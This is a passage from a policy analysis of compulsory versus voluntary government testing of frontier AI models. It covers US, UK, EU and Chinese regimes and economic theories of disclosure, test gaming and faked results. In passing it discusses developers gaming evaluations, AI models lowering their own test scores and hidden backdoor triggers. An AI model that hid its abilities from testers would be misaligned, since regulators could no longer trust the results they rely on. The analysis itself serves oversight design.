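Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed a narrower duty in July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5061, would require a developer to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. The agency would get the model's weights, along with the configuration files and software needed to run them.

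The access clause does not mention training data, the developer's own test results or conversations with its staff. Testers would have the model but little of the developer's knowledge, as with an open model. According to Charnock and colleagues, three weeks is also usually too short to design new tests.

One part of the bill could produce information that existing tests do not, by letting companies that run critical infrastructure, and their software suppliers, use a secure facility to see how an unreleased model affects their own systems. AISI's cyber ranges are simulations, so a power company might learn more about its own exposure by testing its real software than from any general score.

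S. 5061 defines a frontier model by ability instead of computing power. It covers models that perform well, or could after modification, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A new board at NIST would develop the evaluations used to decide which models qualify. This definition can cover a dangerous model trained with too little computing power to meet the threshold in S. 2938. But a developer could escape the duty altogether if its model scored low enough, so it would have a reason to hold down the score before compulsory access began. The board would include both independent experts and experts from AI companies. Members would have to stay out of decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers, but they would still know a good deal about the tests.

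If a model tested poorly, the NSA would offer guidance that the developer would be free to ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes this as "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The law firm notes that developers would not have to wait for the agency to finish its tests before releasing a model, and that the bill has no procedure for resolving disputes about results. The bill also doesn't specify how companies would take part in a classified review.

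S. 5061 would set a minimum fine of $100,000 a day for withholding access. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day, that is about 7% of revenue. The minimum fine in S. 2938 would be about 73%. Either minimum would be a much smaller share of a larger developer's revenue, although courts could impose more. S. 5061 would also require the attorney general to give an offender seven days' notice, and the developer could remedy the violation by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. That remedy would not work for a model with public weights.

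In September Warner tried again with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which called for access 45 days before release, more than double the earlier period. The extra time would make it easier to follow up a surprising result. He asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 29 September, but the Republican senator Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to stop it. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

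| Law or bill | When testers get access | What they get | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | When the Commission has grounds to ask | Up to the access that the company's own staff have, or more | Possible restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Chinese assessment rules (in force) | Before public launch | Mostly the filtered service's answers to questions | The company must try again |
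| S. 2938 (proposed) | On request, from the start of training | Code, data, weights and training details | A report, with no bar on release |
| S. 5061 (proposed) | At least 21 days before release | Weights and the software to run them | Voluntary guidance |

### Private auditors and state laws

The main proposal in the House of Representatives would rely on private auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk frameworks and reports, and to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to check them. CAISI would certify the auditors. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). The two representatives later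 introduced a bill containing the audit and transparency requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Unlike a model test, an audit of this kind checks whether a company has an adequate safety framework and follows it. A company could follow its framework and still have a model with an ability that nobody had thought to look for. However, auditors would see internal procedures that government testers seldom see, and might notice that a company had changed how it prepared models for testing.

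According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, but not to give a government tester routine access before release.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), released by the Governor of California on 18 November, set out recommendations for independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. The state would set baseline standards and could order a shutdown in an emergency. Testing during training would give testers more time than AISI usually gets. The recommendations are not yet law, but California has already passed measures to create a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors.

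### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The two companies with the longest record of voluntary testing have both asked Congress to make it compulsory. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, argued that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a launch.

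Khan (2026), in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares the blueprint's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, noted that the developer could release the model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concluded that the requirement would only be as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. This is a serious limitation because CAISI is so small.

The deadline also affects the developer's incentive to help testers. If the model can be released on the due date even if testing is unfinished, the developer loses nothing when testers struggle with a badly documented tool or wait three days for an answer. S. 5061 and the blueprint share this weakness. If release had to wait for the tests, the same delays would cost the developer money, and it would have good reason to put its best engineers on the problem. But a slow or understaffed agency could then hold up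 a harmless model.

Khan also pointed out that there are no agreed ways to measure some of the risks in the blueprint, such as loss of control. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods with the companies. The companies have much of the necessary expertise, and AISI and CAISI already depend on it, but a developer that helps write a compulsory test also learns how to prepare for it. Khan noted that the government could instead acquire the access and talent to run evaluations itself. Because there are only about five frontier developers to assess, Khan thought this might be faster and more independent than building an industry of private assessors.

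Under the blueprint's transparency rules, the developer would write its own safety framework and report and decide what to leave out as a trade secret. Khan proposed that the developer file an unredacted version confidentially with a regulator, who could check whether anything important was missing. That version would also show government testers whether the developer's own tests had found something that theirs had not.

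Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, came out eight days after OpenAI's and called for government authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". Khan compared the proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Quartz (2026) reported that the proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, but only from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development. Anthropic also wanted them to publish a summary of the results, and a report on their overall risks at least every six months.

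A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October would let officials block a model only if it posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, which drew on *Politico*. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess an AI company and its models. The company could pay the evaluator as long as this did not affect the evaluator's independence.

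Showing that a model meets those thresholds would take more evidence than most voluntary evaluations have tried to provide. To argue that a model could cause $1 billion in damage, officials would need a test score and evidence about likely attackers, their targets and the defences protecting those targets. The developer would have strong reason to dispute that evidence, and to supply better evidence of its own, such as proof that its safeguards worked.

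Both companies would benefit from parts of what they proposed. OpenAI wanted a federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, and Khan warned that compulsory audits and evaluations could hinder start-ups trying to reach the frontier. Still, both companies have had government testers examine their models, and neither treated a legal duty as incompatible with useful testing.

### Voluntary access with export controls in the background

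In Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, the Trump administration told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme of up to 30 days' access, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the testing framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested edits.

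Companies that help write the terms of access are more likely to accept them, and may give testers better advice about what is feasible. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the companies' edits made the access deeper or shallower. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office publicised a letter in which five Democratic senators pressed the administration about this secrecy and about how it judges a model's risk to national security.

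Developers may also have less choice than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, less than two weeks after the executive order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model. LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. It called this a "de facto licensing regime" and argued that Congress should pass a proper framework.

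A developer that agreed to a test that summer knew that the government could take a product off the market even without a testing law. It may have cooperated because it valued the government's help, or because refusing looked dangerous. It also had some reason to fear what officials would do with a bad result. American testing since June is therefore imperfect evidence of how developers behave when they have nothing to fear from the government. A statute that clearly limited how the government could use a result might even feel less threatening to a company than an agreement with no such limits.

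Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have since made further voluntary commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reported that they had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These promises concern the companies' internal controls, and an auditor could satisfy them without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

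Senate negotiators discussed a different approach that month. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models, and that would have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

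### Britain's case for agreement

British ministers have defended voluntary access as part of a wider approach to regulation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records the evidence that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, gave to Parliament on 25 February 2026. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked which regulators could stop a company from deploying a risky AI system. Narayan's main example was the law on automated decision-making, which sets conditions that organisations must meet in advance. In most other areas, regulators check compliance after release.

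Chakrabarti objected that Britain did not require prior approval for AI as it did for medicines. Narayan replied that AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and that Britain had instead built up AISI, which could "work very closely with large model developers" and assess models before release. He called this combination "an appropriate starting position". He had earlier warned that static regulation might not suit where the technology was going.

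This is a reasonable argument for having expert staff inside government, and AISI's record supports it. It is a weaker argument for letting developers decide whether to grant access, because a government could employ the same experts and also give them a legal right to the models. Narayan spoke six months before Anthropic reportedly declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, has called for a regulator that can compel access. In September, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee strengthened the case for legislation with its list of missing powers. The government has not yet taken up the idea. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.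 That order has some merit after Washington's intervention in the autumn, but it leaves AISI dependent on goodwill in the meantime.

### Arguments about information and arguments about power

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute made the case for compulsory testing in a letter to US Senate leaders on 16 September. They wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public had any meaningful insight into what the models could do.

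These claims are about information, and the gaps in the voluntary record partly support them. But the claim about meaningful insight is too strong, given the companies' own incident reports and AISI's published findings on GPT-6 Astra.

The letter's other main argument is that governments, not companies, should set binding safety standards. Newsom made the same point, saying that leaving regulation to the companies was "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". This argument is about who should have the authority to decide, so someone could accept it even if compulsory tests were slightly less informative, or believe the tests would reveal more and still think the government should not have that much power over a private company.

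*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a more ambitious way to gather information, in which teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at major banks and nuclear plants, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards while developers were building a model, instead of arriving near its release. An examiner who was there for months might overhear useful remarks that an engineer wouldn't think to put in a formal answer. Companies would face penalties for knowingly concealing serious risks or recklessly disregarding warning signs. The penalty for recklessness could discourage testing, because a company that ran fewer tests would find fewer warning signs it could be punished for disregarding.

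Opponents have mostly raised other concerns. Roll Call reported that the trade association NetChoice objected to the audits and data sharing in the House draft because they could endanger trade secrets. Confidentiality does affect what testers can learn, since a company that fears leaks may give them as little as it can. The Commission's rules address this with confidentiality duties and checks on the experts' own security. S. 5061 would restrict what outside researchers who used the NSA's facility could publish, to protect classified and proprietary information, so the government could learn more from compulsory tests while the public learned less.

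Narayan's objections concerned expertise and flexibility, and NetChoice's concerned secrets. Neither argued that compulsion would make developers less candid. That concern arises more naturally from the record of testing, where engineers volunteered help that none of these bills would have required. How much of that help they would still offer under compulsion depends on what a developer stands to lose by giving it, and the bills differ more on that than on almost anything else.

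## What economic theory predicts about compelled testing

For more than forty years, economists have studied what happens when a company knows, or could find out, something unwelcome about its product and outsiders want to know it too. They developed their theories with shoppers, car makers, borrowers and students in mind. Each theory's prediction applies to AI testing only to the extent that its assumptions about what the company knows, what it can hide and what it could lose also hold for AI developers.

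### Why silence can reveal bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why companies might reveal bad news without a law requiring it. Suppose five developers have models with risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each developer knows its own number, can prove it, and wants outsiders to think its model is safe. If all five kept quiet, outsiders would assume each model had the average risk, 3, so the developers with risks of 1 and 2 would do better to prove their numbers. Outsiders would then assume the silent developers averaged 4, so the one with a risk of 3 would come forward. The remaining two average 4.5, so the developer with a risk of 4 would also come forward, and outsiders could infer that the last model's risk was 5. Economists call this process unravelling.

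If AI testing worked this way, compulsory access would be unnecessary, because developers with safe models would invite testers in and a government could treat a refusal as a sign of danger.

However, unravelling depends on companies being able to prove good news. A developer can show that its model has an ability by demonstrating it, but showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder, because better elicitation might bring it out. A developer with a safe model therefore gains less from testing than it would in Grossman's theory.

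The company must also lose something by staying silent. Shoppers pay less for a product they distrust, but many of the people a dangerous AI model could hurt are not the developer's customers. A business that buys a coding assistant may not care whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen. AISI and CAISI cannot delay a launch, so a developer that refuses them access may lose very little.

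Developers can also have innocent reasons for refusing access. Anthropic reportedly kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI and did not publicly confirm why, so AISI could not have concluded from the refusal alone that the model was unusually dangerous.

Unravelling can also fail because outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose, as the economist Ronald Dye described in 1985. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies the same idea to companies that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. Companies that have found a serious risk can stay silent and "ride on the coattails" of companies that never checked.

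In a hypothetical example, developers' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only half of the developers have measured theirs. Outsiders should then assume a risk of about 59 for any developer that stays silent. Developers that have measured a lower risk will prove it, and those that have measured a higher one will stay silent. The silent group therefore includes developers that never measured, whose risks average 50, and developers hiding a bad result, whose risks average about 79. The group's overall average is about 59, so the assumption is correct on average but badly underestimates a silent developer with a risk of 95. If 90% of developers had measured their risks, outsiders should assume about 76.

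Outsiders can therefore learn more from silence when they are confident a company has run the test. Nobody doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic measure their models' hacking skills. But before July 2026, a developer that said nothing about unsanctioned attacks during tests might never have looked for them.

This suggests a modest law that would require developers to disclose which tests they had run, but not the results. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not find out whether a company had information about its risks, but they point out that a state can make people testify under oath. AISI has no such power. With reliable lists of tests, a government could draw stronger conclusions when developers withheld results.

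Developers that volunteer for testing may also be able to choose the test. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who decide how to have a product tested before they know its quality. It finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and that a planner could get better information by raising the standard for certification. This result applies less to AISI, which writes its own tests, than to the private auditors in the House bill and in Anthropic's draft, whom developers would hire themselves. A strict legal minimum for those audits could make them more informative, even with developers still paying for them.

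### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Dye assumes that some companies have information and others do not, whereas Polinsky and Shavell's model lets companies decide whether to get it. They found that a duty to disclose lowers a test's value to the company, because the company can no longer withhold a bad result.

Suppose a product's harm is equally likely to be mild or severe. The company would make a profit of 64 if buyers knew the harm was mild, 16 if they knew it was severe, and 36 if they knew only that the chances were equal. Under a duty to disclose, a company that tests makes 64 or 16, and one that doesn't test makes 36:

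value of a test with a duty to disclose = (64 + 16) / 2 − 36 = 4

Now suppose that disclosure is voluntary and two thirds of companies test. The third that get good news publish it, the third that get bad news hide it, and the remaining third never tested. Half of the silent companies are therefore hiding something. Buyers become warier of all silent companies, whose profit falls to 25. A company that tests now makes 64 or 25, and one that doesn't test makes 25:

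value of a test with voluntary disclosure = (64 + 25) / 2 − 25 = 19.5

If the test costs 10, the company will run it when disclosure is voluntary but not when it is compulsory. It tests in the voluntary case because it can hide a bad result and will look suspicious if it has no good result to show.

*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines the case where tests are free. Even then, a duty to disclose results can discourage testing. Without the duty, buyers suspect that a silent company has tested and is hiding the result, so it may as well test and publish. When companies obey a duty to disclose, buyers assume that a silent company hasn't tested, so a company that fears a bad result can protect itself by not testing.

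Polinsky and Shavell concluded that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure could be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing, but outsiders see only the favorable results of the extra tests. Those results help shoppers who would otherwise have avoided a safe product, but they are less useful to a government that mainly wants warnings.

Polinsky and Shavell treat a product's harm as fixed, so in their model a company that learns about it can only disclose it or keep quiet. An AI developer can often repair a weakness before release, which benefits the public even if nobody outside the company hears about it. A rule that discouraged developers from looking for weaknesses could therefore do more damage than their analysis suggests.

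AI developers cannot always avoid finding out what dangerous abilities their models have, though. A model that finds and fixes faults in software for customers can probably find them for attackers too, so ordinary product testing will reveal much of its hacking ability. Few customers want a model that can help make a biological weapon, and a developer could easily skip an expensive study of whether it can. A duty to disclose would be most likely to discourage studies like this.

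Compulsory access could also give developers a reason to test more. Polinsky and Shavell's theory assumes that only the company can test the product, but if officials are going to test a model anyway, its developer gains little by not knowing about its flaws and would probably prefer to find a serious one first. A law that gives officials access to the model should therefore discourage internal testing less than one that requires the developer to hand over its test results. However, officials also need the developer's results to interpret their own.

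The law can require testing as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would not discourage testing if a government could perfectly control what companies test, but in practice regulators know too little to do this. For example, American bicycle makers must test the brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and they need not test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

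The same problem would affect AI laws. A statute could require developers to test for the four risks on Anthropic's list. But AISI discovered the attacks of July 2026 during an exercise meant to compare two cyber ranges, and legislators could not have required a test for that behaviour before anyone had thought of it. A government still depends on the curiosity of the developer's staff to find unfamiliar dangers, and a duty to disclose could discourage that curiosity.

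Not all economists think less testing is a loss. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers could spend too much on investigating their goods if disclosure was voluntary, and that compulsory disclosure was better for society. Some of what a seller learns is mere foreknowledge, which doesn't make the goods more valuable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* qualifies this result, finding that compulsory disclosure leads to the best outcome if buyers and sellers start out equally informed, but not if sellers know more before they investigate.

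AI developers know more from the start, because they chose the training data and watched the model develop. Their findings about a dangerous ability can also prevent harm. Shavell's result therefore only weakly supports compulsory disclosure in AI.

Liability can matter more than the disclosure rule. Polinsky and Shavell found that mandatory and voluntary disclosure give the same result if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers don't need to worry about harm because they expect compensation, and the company wants to know the risk so that it can set the right price. This holds only if the company would actually pay. An AI developer could go bankrupt long before it compensated everyone hurt in a disaster, and victims might never learn which model the attacker used.

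### How higher stakes can muddle a score

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) drops the assumption in disclosure theories that a test result is genuine once someone has it. In this theory, people differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. As the stakes rise, people's results reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

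Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give a simple version of this:

x = η + mβγ

Here x is the score, η is the natural score, γ is gaming ability, m is how easy the score is to manipulate, and β is how strongly a decision depends on the score. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer wants a low score, so the plus sign becomes a minus.

Suppose developer A's model has a natural danger score of 60, and developer B's has 80. B is also better at gaming the test: each unit of stakes takes 5 points off its score but only 1 point off A's. With no stakes, the tester sees 60 and 80. When the stakes are 4, the scores are 56 and 60. When the stakes are 6, they are 54 and 50, so the more dangerous model looks safer.

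If both developers were equally good at gaming, their scores would fall by the same amount, and a tester who knew the amount could add it back. Scores lose information because developers differ in gaming ability and the tester can't see the difference. Suppose the two qualities have equal variance and are unrelated, and m is 1. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models is 1 / (1 + β²), which is a half when β is 1 and a fifth when β is 2.

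AI developers probably meet this assumption, because they differ in size, staff and methods, and outsiders know little about how well each could steer a model's test results. If the companies with the most capable models are also the best at shaping model behaviour, more information would be lost than in the formula, because the most dangerous models would lose the most points. Theory can't settle how much preparation changes AI test results.

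In this theory, a developer's incentive to game a test depends on the stakes, not on whether it consented. A developer that volunteered for testing in the summer of 2026, with export controls in the background, may have had more reason to game its test than it would under S. 2938, which compels access but sets no pass mark.

Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, show that raising the stakes of a test can make it more informative. When leading Brazilian universities adopted a national exam for admissions, its scores became better at predicting how students would do at university, apparently because students had prepared by learning useful skills. Tests of AI safeguards could work in a similar way, since a developer that prepares by strengthening its safeguards makes its model safer, whereas hiding a dangerous ability during the test does not.

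Frankel and Kartik advise decision-makers to respond to the score on a test that people can game less than the data seem to justify. In their example, a decision-maker keeps adjusting to people's behaviour until a one-point rise in the score changes the decision by 0.7 points, which is what the data justify. If the decision-maker instead promises to respond by only 0.6 points, people game the score less, so it becomes more accurate and each point now justifies a response of, say, 0.75. The decision-maker then responds slightly too little to the score, but still makes better decisions than before because the score is more accurate.

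A government could follow this advice by promising never to block an AI model on one test score alone. The promise would be hard to keep, because a minister who saw a terrible score would want to act on it. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) offers a solution to this problem, in which an intermediary sees the details and passes on a less precise score. AISI could, for example, give ministers a broad rating instead of an exact success rate. Developers would have less reason to dispute small differences in scores, but ministers would lose detail that might help them choose a response.

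A government can also give compelled results less weight than voluntary ones. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik find it puzzling that some American universities stopped requiring admission tests, since a university that has the scores can choose how much weight to put on them. Similarly, one more test result should not leave a sensible government worse off. Compulsion does harm only if it changes how developers behave, for example by ending the informal help that made earlier results useful.

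*Muddled Information* also warns that when more people see a result, the person being tested has more reason to game it, so the original observer may learn less. When AISI identified models only by colour in May 2024, the public learned less, but the developers may have had less reason to manipulate the tests. A law requiring institutes to publish every score would have the opposite effect.

Repeated testing may not solve the problem. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) studies an investor who watches a company's performance over time and can pull out, while the company can secretly inflate the figures at a cost. It finds that expected performance often jumps shortly before the investor pulls out, and that too much transparency can make it harder to learn. If both sides are patient enough, the investor learns nothing useful from the figures. AI testers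 are better placed because they can change their tests and, with enough access, look inside the model. But a regulator that tracked one published score through many releases would be in much the same position as the investor.

### A test that allows for cheating

A government that knows companies may cheat can design its test with this in mind. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, look for the best test when a company can secretly fake its result at a cost. The best test usually has a stricter pass mark than the regulator needs, and some safe companies cheat to reach it.

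Suppose a safety scale runs from −10 to +10, and any AI model at 0 or above is safe enough. Passing is worth £10 million to a developer, and faking costs £1 million a point. If the pass mark is 0, the developer of a model at −4 will fake a pass for £4 million. If the pass mark is +10, faking a pass would cost that developer £14 million, which is more than a pass is worth. The developer of a safe model at +3 would have to fake 7 points for £7 million, which is still worthwhile. With the higher pass mark, all the safe models pass and all the unsafe ones fail, even though most of the developers that passed have cheated.

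If faking costs only £500,000 a point, the developer of a model just below 0 can reach +10 for about £5 million, so even the strictest pass mark doesn't deter it from faking. The best test then has to let some unsafe models through at random, about half of those just below 0 and a quarter of those at −5. That gives their developers a good enough chance of passing honestly that faking isn't worth the money. But a government would find it hard to defend releasing an AI model by lottery after finding it dangerous.

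Raising the cost of faking would be more realistic, and compulsion could help because a voluntary scheme can threaten a developer's reputation but not impose a fine. Perez-Richet and Skreta count both expected fines and reputational damage among the costs of faking. In the example, a 5% chance of a £200 million fine would add £10 million to the cost.

A regulator's power to block releases can make test results less honest, because it gives developers more reason to fake a pass. A law that blocked models with bad scores but rarely punished deception could therefore produce less honest results than voluntary testing. Results could be more honest than under voluntary testing if the law punished deception heavily and bad scores more mildly.

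Detecting faking directly also helps. A tester that can see how much a company has manipulated a result can discount it accordingly, so the company gains less from the manipulation. Perez-Richet and Skreta found that detection matters most when faking takes little money or effort. If it takes none, a test cannot be informative unless the tester has some way to detect faking. This is a strong case for giving testers access to training records and the model's internals.

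The theory assumes that the regulator knows what faking a test result costs, but in AI testing nobody outside the company has a reliable figure. It also assumes that the company does the faking, whereas an AI model can lower its own score. A fine can make the developer look harder for this behavior, but it gives the model no reason to stop.

### Whether to announce the questions

A tester that cannot check everything has to decide how much to reveal about what it will check. Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) compares this to policing a road. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police keep their locations secret, drivers either slow down everywhere or decide that the risk is small enough to ignore. Lazear found that the better choice depends on how hard it is to comply and to monitor compliance. For example,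 it is better to tell students exactly what will be on the exam if they find learning difficult.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of dangerous request that an AI model should refuse. The tester can check only ten, and the developer loses £10 million for each weakness the tester finds. If the ten are secret, each weakness has a 10% chance of being found, so its expected cost to the developer is £1 million.

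| Cost of fixing each weakness | Test topics secret | Test topics announced |
|---|---|---|
| £500,000 | The developer fixes all 100 | The developer fixes the ten on the test |
| £2 million | The developer fixes none | The developer fixes the ten on the test |

Secrecy works much better when repairs are cheap. When they are expensive, an announced test at least gets ten weaknesses fixed.

Lazear, however, studies how to get people to do more, not how to measure what they have done. In the expensive case, the developer passes every check in the announced test while 90 of the 100 weaknesses remain. Under the secret test, the model fails every check, which accurately reflects its condition. The announced test makes the model slightly safer but gives the government a misleading result.

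A government therefore has little reason to announce its questions when it is measuring a dangerous ability. When it is testing safeguards, it might reasonably announce a few questions that are very expensive to build, keep the rest secret, and treat a pass on the announced questions as evidence only about the safeguards they test. Under China's assessment rules, the company writes its own question bank, which is close to announcing every question.

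A tester with few staff could also choose models at random. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that police who want to minimize crime may do best with occasional, randomly chosen periods of heavy surveillance. An AI institute might likewise learn more by testing a few randomly chosen models thoroughly than by giving every model the same brief check. This would be difficult under a voluntary scheme, because a developer could decline when its model was chosen. Compulsory access would prevent that, provided the law did not require the same test for every model.

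### When wider coverage makes up for weaker tests

These theories disagree about whether compulsion would make each test better or worse, but they agree that it would bring in developers who would otherwise refuse. Hypothetical figures show how much worse the tests could get before the extra coverage stopped being worthwhile.

If developers voluntarily submit 60% of dangerous models and the tests detect 90% of those, the voluntary scheme catches 54% of all dangerous models (0.6 × 0.9). A compulsory scheme tests every dangerous model, so it catches more than the voluntary scheme only if its tests still detect more than 54% of them.

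The 60% is the share of dangerous models that the voluntary scheme reaches. This share is lower than the share of all models submitted if the riskiest developers are the ones who refuse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous and developers submit 600. If the 600 include 120 of the dangerous models, the scheme reaches 60% of them and the threshold is 54%. If the 600 include only 80, the scheme reaches 40% and the threshold falls to 36%.

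| Share of dangerous models that developers submit voluntarily | Sensitivity that compulsory tests must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 81% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 20% | 18% |

The table also shows that compulsion is a poor choice when nearly all the leading developers volunteer, because a law would add few models and could weaken many good tests. Britain and the United States may have been near the top row for some of the models they cared about most, at least until Anthropic reportedly held back Mythos 5.1. That case and Washington's intervention show that a country can move down the table quickly.

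A single figure for sensitivity leaves out differences between developers. Those who would have volunteered might stay fairly open under a new law, while the others do as little as possible. If sensitivity were 80% for the first group and 30% for the second, the compulsory scheme would catch 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, or 60%, of dangerous models. That is more than the voluntary scheme would catch, even with poor tests of the reluctant developers' models. The law does worse only if the former volunteers become much less cooperative, so a government should watch them closely after any change.

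Under a voluntary scheme, a refusal can itself be informative, an advantage the thresholds leave out. When developers submit only 80 of the 200 dangerous models, the 400 models they hold back include the other 120. A tester who knew this pattern should raise their estimate of the chance that an untested model is dangerous from 20% to 30%. This is a weak form of unravelling. Under compulsion everyone submits, so the government loses this clue.

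The thresholds also don't account for false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, the voluntary scheme in the 54% case catches 108 dangerous models and wrongly flags 48 harmless ones. A compulsory scheme with a sensitivity of 60% catches 120 and wrongly flags 80. It therefore catches 12 more dangerous models and wrongly flags 32 more harmless ones. That could be a good trade if a flag leads to another test, but a bad one if it stops a launch.

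Dangerous models also differ in how much they matter. Catching one that could help someone start a pandemic may be worth more than catching a dozen that could help with minor fraud, so the threshold should be lower if developers tend to hold back their most dangerous models and higher if they tend to submit them.

Finally, the comparison assumes that testers can handle the extra work. Testing 1,000 models instead of 600 with the same staff would leave 40% less time for each one. Sensitivity could then fall even if every developer cooperated fully, and a legislature could prevent that only by paying for more testers.

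## Measurements of how access and preparation change test results

Whether wider coverage is worth having depends on how much less sensitive tests would become under compulsion, which cannot be determined from theory. Several studies offer better evidence by testing the same or similar models under different conditions, although none changed the developer's legal duties. They measured how much results changed when testers had less computing power, counted successes differently, or received a version of the model that the developer had chosen for the test. A law could affect all three conditions.

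### Levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues sorted testers' access into three levels to help clarify what "appropriate" means in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Companies can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Level | Use of the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, including to a safeguards-off version and to versions from earlier in training; the model's written reasoning | Topics left out of the training data, details of the safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | At least 20 business days |
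| 2 | All of level 1, plus extra training on the tester's examples and the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | All of level 1, plus the settings used to run the model and a detailed account of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | All of level 2, plus a full view of the model's internal activity and the means to change it | All of level 2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

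Even level 1, the lowest, requires more time than testers have often had. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 21 days in S. 5061 include only 15 business days, so the bill would give testers less time than level 1 requires, but more access to the model.

Charnock and colleagues think that one kind of access can sometimes make up for a shortage of another, though they don't think the kinds are interchangeable. Testers who can see the probabilities behind an answer, for instance, need fewer repeated queries to get a precise result. But if a model has a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, a tester who can only send queries will probably miss it, even with a complete description of the training data.

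The levels categorize access but do not measure its effect on test results. As of January, no outside evaluator had tried level 3 on a closed model, so the case for it rested on work with open models. It is therefore unclear how much a frontier model's results would change between level 1 and level 3.

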